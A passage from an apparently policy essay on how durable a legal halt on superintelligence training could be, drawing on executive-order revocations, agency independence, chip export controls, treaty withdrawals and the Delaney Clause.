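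The four risks would not really be independent. Trump's first-day order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. Lowande and Poznansky point out that one order by President Reagan in 1986 revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data. Most of the revoked orders were obsolete, but a statistical model that treats each revocation as a separate decision will still give misleading results.

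At the opposite extreme, the only threat is a hostile government that drops all four rules at once, with a 2% chance each year. The chance of keeping all four for 20 years is then 67%, compared with 20% when the risks are independent. But the chance of losing all four is 33%, compared with only about 1% when the risks are independent and nobody restores lost rules. A country that had lost only its export controls would still have inspectors and a register of chips, and could probably repair the damage much faster than one that had lost all four rules.

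The yearly risk would also change. If Ragusa's pattern held, it would peak around the tenth year, and a halt that lasted longer might come to seem normal. But better training methods could raise the risk over time, because an illegal project would become cheaper every year unless the ban on research worked.

### Why a short gap could be enough

Most regulation can tolerate interruptions. If a government suspended an air pollution limit for 146 days in 20 years, the limit would still be in force 98% of the time. People would breathe dirtier air on those days, but the air would improve once the government restored the limit.

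A ban on superintelligence could also be in force for 98% of a 20-year period and fail completely. In the remaining 146 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at its theoretical top speed could complete 12 training runs of 10^26 operations each. Restoring the ban would not eliminate the resulting models, particularly if someone had published or stolen the weights.

What developers could do in a gap depends on what is ready when it opens. If the big clusters were idle and their engineers were nearby, a developer could start training immediately. If nobody had more than 16 H100s in one place, the limit for unmonitored groups in MIRI's draft treaty, each owner could complete only about a fifth of a 10^24 FLOP training run in 146 days. Owners would pool their chips, but they would first have to find a suitable building and enough power.

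Measures with physical effects tend to be harder to reverse, which is a reason to prefer them. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had revoked 21% of executive orders that release, move, alter or assign government property or staff, compared with 30% of orders whose effects are easier to reverse. Revoking an order with physical effects may also change little. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then much of the equipment was scrap, and soldiers in Michigan had blown up the old armoured vehicles for target practice.

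Dismantling data centres would be expensive, and governments would probably have to compensate the owners. It would also be wasteful if researchers soon found a safe way to continue. Moving chips into monitored storage would give less protection, since a government could return them, but after a political decision to do so, it would still take some weeks or months to begin a large training run.

### Making a rule harder to undo

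A statute is harder to undo than an executive order because repealing it usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* notes that Congress can ratify an order a president has already issued, so it doesn't have to write a statute from scratch. Passing a statute still takes time and compromise, and the 60-vote rule that protects it also makes it hard to tighten when technology changes. A statute also cannot make a reluctant president enforce it, as the TikTok ban showed.

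If an agency rule is the best that supporters can get, the agency should finish it well before an election. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can overturn rules from the last months of the previous administration. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* explains that the president who made those rules is no longer in office to veto the repeal. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. A rule cancelled this way would therefore be much harder to restore than one the agency had stopped enforcing.

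An independent agency could keep enforcing a halt that a new president disliked. Congress has set up several agencies under boards whose members serve fixed terms, and has tried to stop presidents from removing them without good cause. This protection has become weaker. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without accusing them of misconduct. In September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case. Independence would also make it harder for voters to replace the people running the halt authority if they thought it was abusing its powers.

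An agency also needs money that a hostile Congress can't easily withhold. Congress tried to arrange this for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by funding it from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly spending bills, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to ask for more money, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half, using a bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. New York's new AI office will be funded by fees from large developers, so a halt would shrink the industry that pays for its enforcement. But secure funding removes one of the legislature's few ways to restrain an agency that has powers to enter and search.

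Lawmakers could let other people enforce the rule, so that officials could not just do nothing, as Commerce could have done in June 2026. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets citizens sue polluters, and sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it fails to do something the act requires. A halt statute could order officials to stop any training run above the limit and let others sue them if they didn't.

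Federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury of their own, and judges might decide that a risk of extinction shared by everyone does not qualify. States would have a somewhat better chance. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change, partly because it was a state with its own coastline to protect. A plaintiff would still need to know about the training run and find a judge willing to act within days. Companies might also use such suits to harass competitors or learn their methods.

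### When rules in several countries help

National bans on training have the same weakness as state bans, because a company can move its work to wherever a ban has ended. Parallel rules make a halt safer only if each of them could stop a dangerous project on its own.

Controls on chip production are more robust. The most advanced chips currently depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Suppose each of the three governments could block production on its own and had a 2% yearly risk of abandoning its controls. If the risks were independent and nobody restored an abandoned control, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one government was still blocking production after 20 years.

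These figures make the arrangement look stronger than it is. The Netherlands tightened its controls under American pressure, so it might well loosen them if the United States changed its mind. China is also trying to build a complete supply chain of its own, and 20 years is a long time to assume that it will fail. Each government would also hold a veto over everyone else's supply, which it might use to win trade concessions unrelated to AI.

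### Treaties end too

A treaty gives a government a reason to keep its promise beyond any that domestic law can provide. If the United States left an agreement with China, it would also free China to build superintelligence, and even a president who cared little about the danger might not want that.

Governments still leave treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles and had no end date. Like many arms-control treaties, it let either side withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, without asking Congress for a vote, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Thirty-two House members sued, but a judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

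North Korea gave far less warning. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave, then suspended the decision one day before the notice ran out. In January 2003 it said that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The treaty has otherwise held up well. It has about 190 members, and in its first 50 years no other country announced that it was leaving. It could survive one departure because North Korea's small arsenal did not make everyone else's restraint pointless. One country that built superintelligence might make that restraint pointless, and if it already had a finished data centre, it would need much less time than the three years and nine months North Korea took.

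Negotiators could demand a longer notice period before withdrawal, or require a departing country to keep its chips under inspection until the period ended. Stricter exit terms would make some governments less willing to join, and a country determined to leave could expel the inspectors anyway.

### When the lasting rule is the wrong one

All these protections would also keep a mistaken rule in force. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The rule, known as the Delaney Clause, worked while laboratories could detect only fairly large amounts. As their instruments improved, they found traces of suspect chemicals that posed almost no risk, and a court ruled in 1992 that the law allowed no exception for them. Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996, 38 years after passing it.

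A fixed compute limit would become too loose if developers learned to do more with less computation. It would be needlessly strict if researchers showed that some large models were safe, and much of the burden would fall on universities and small companies. Winter and Bullock's worry about emergency powers also applies here, because a government could misuse an agency with wide powers of inspection, and the features that protected the agency from its opponents would also make it harder to reform.

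Lawmakers could reduce these risks by making the ban and the duty to inspect hard to change while leaving the numerical limits to a technical body. MIRI's draft does roughly this, and lets the head of that body tighten limits quickly. Making limits quicker to tighten than to loosen suits an irreversible danger, but it also means that limits that are too strict will last longer than limits that are too loose.

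Regular reviews would help correct such errors, provided the halt continued unless lawmakers voted to end it. If a halt instead had to be renewed, as most of the Defense Production Act does, one missed renewal could end it.
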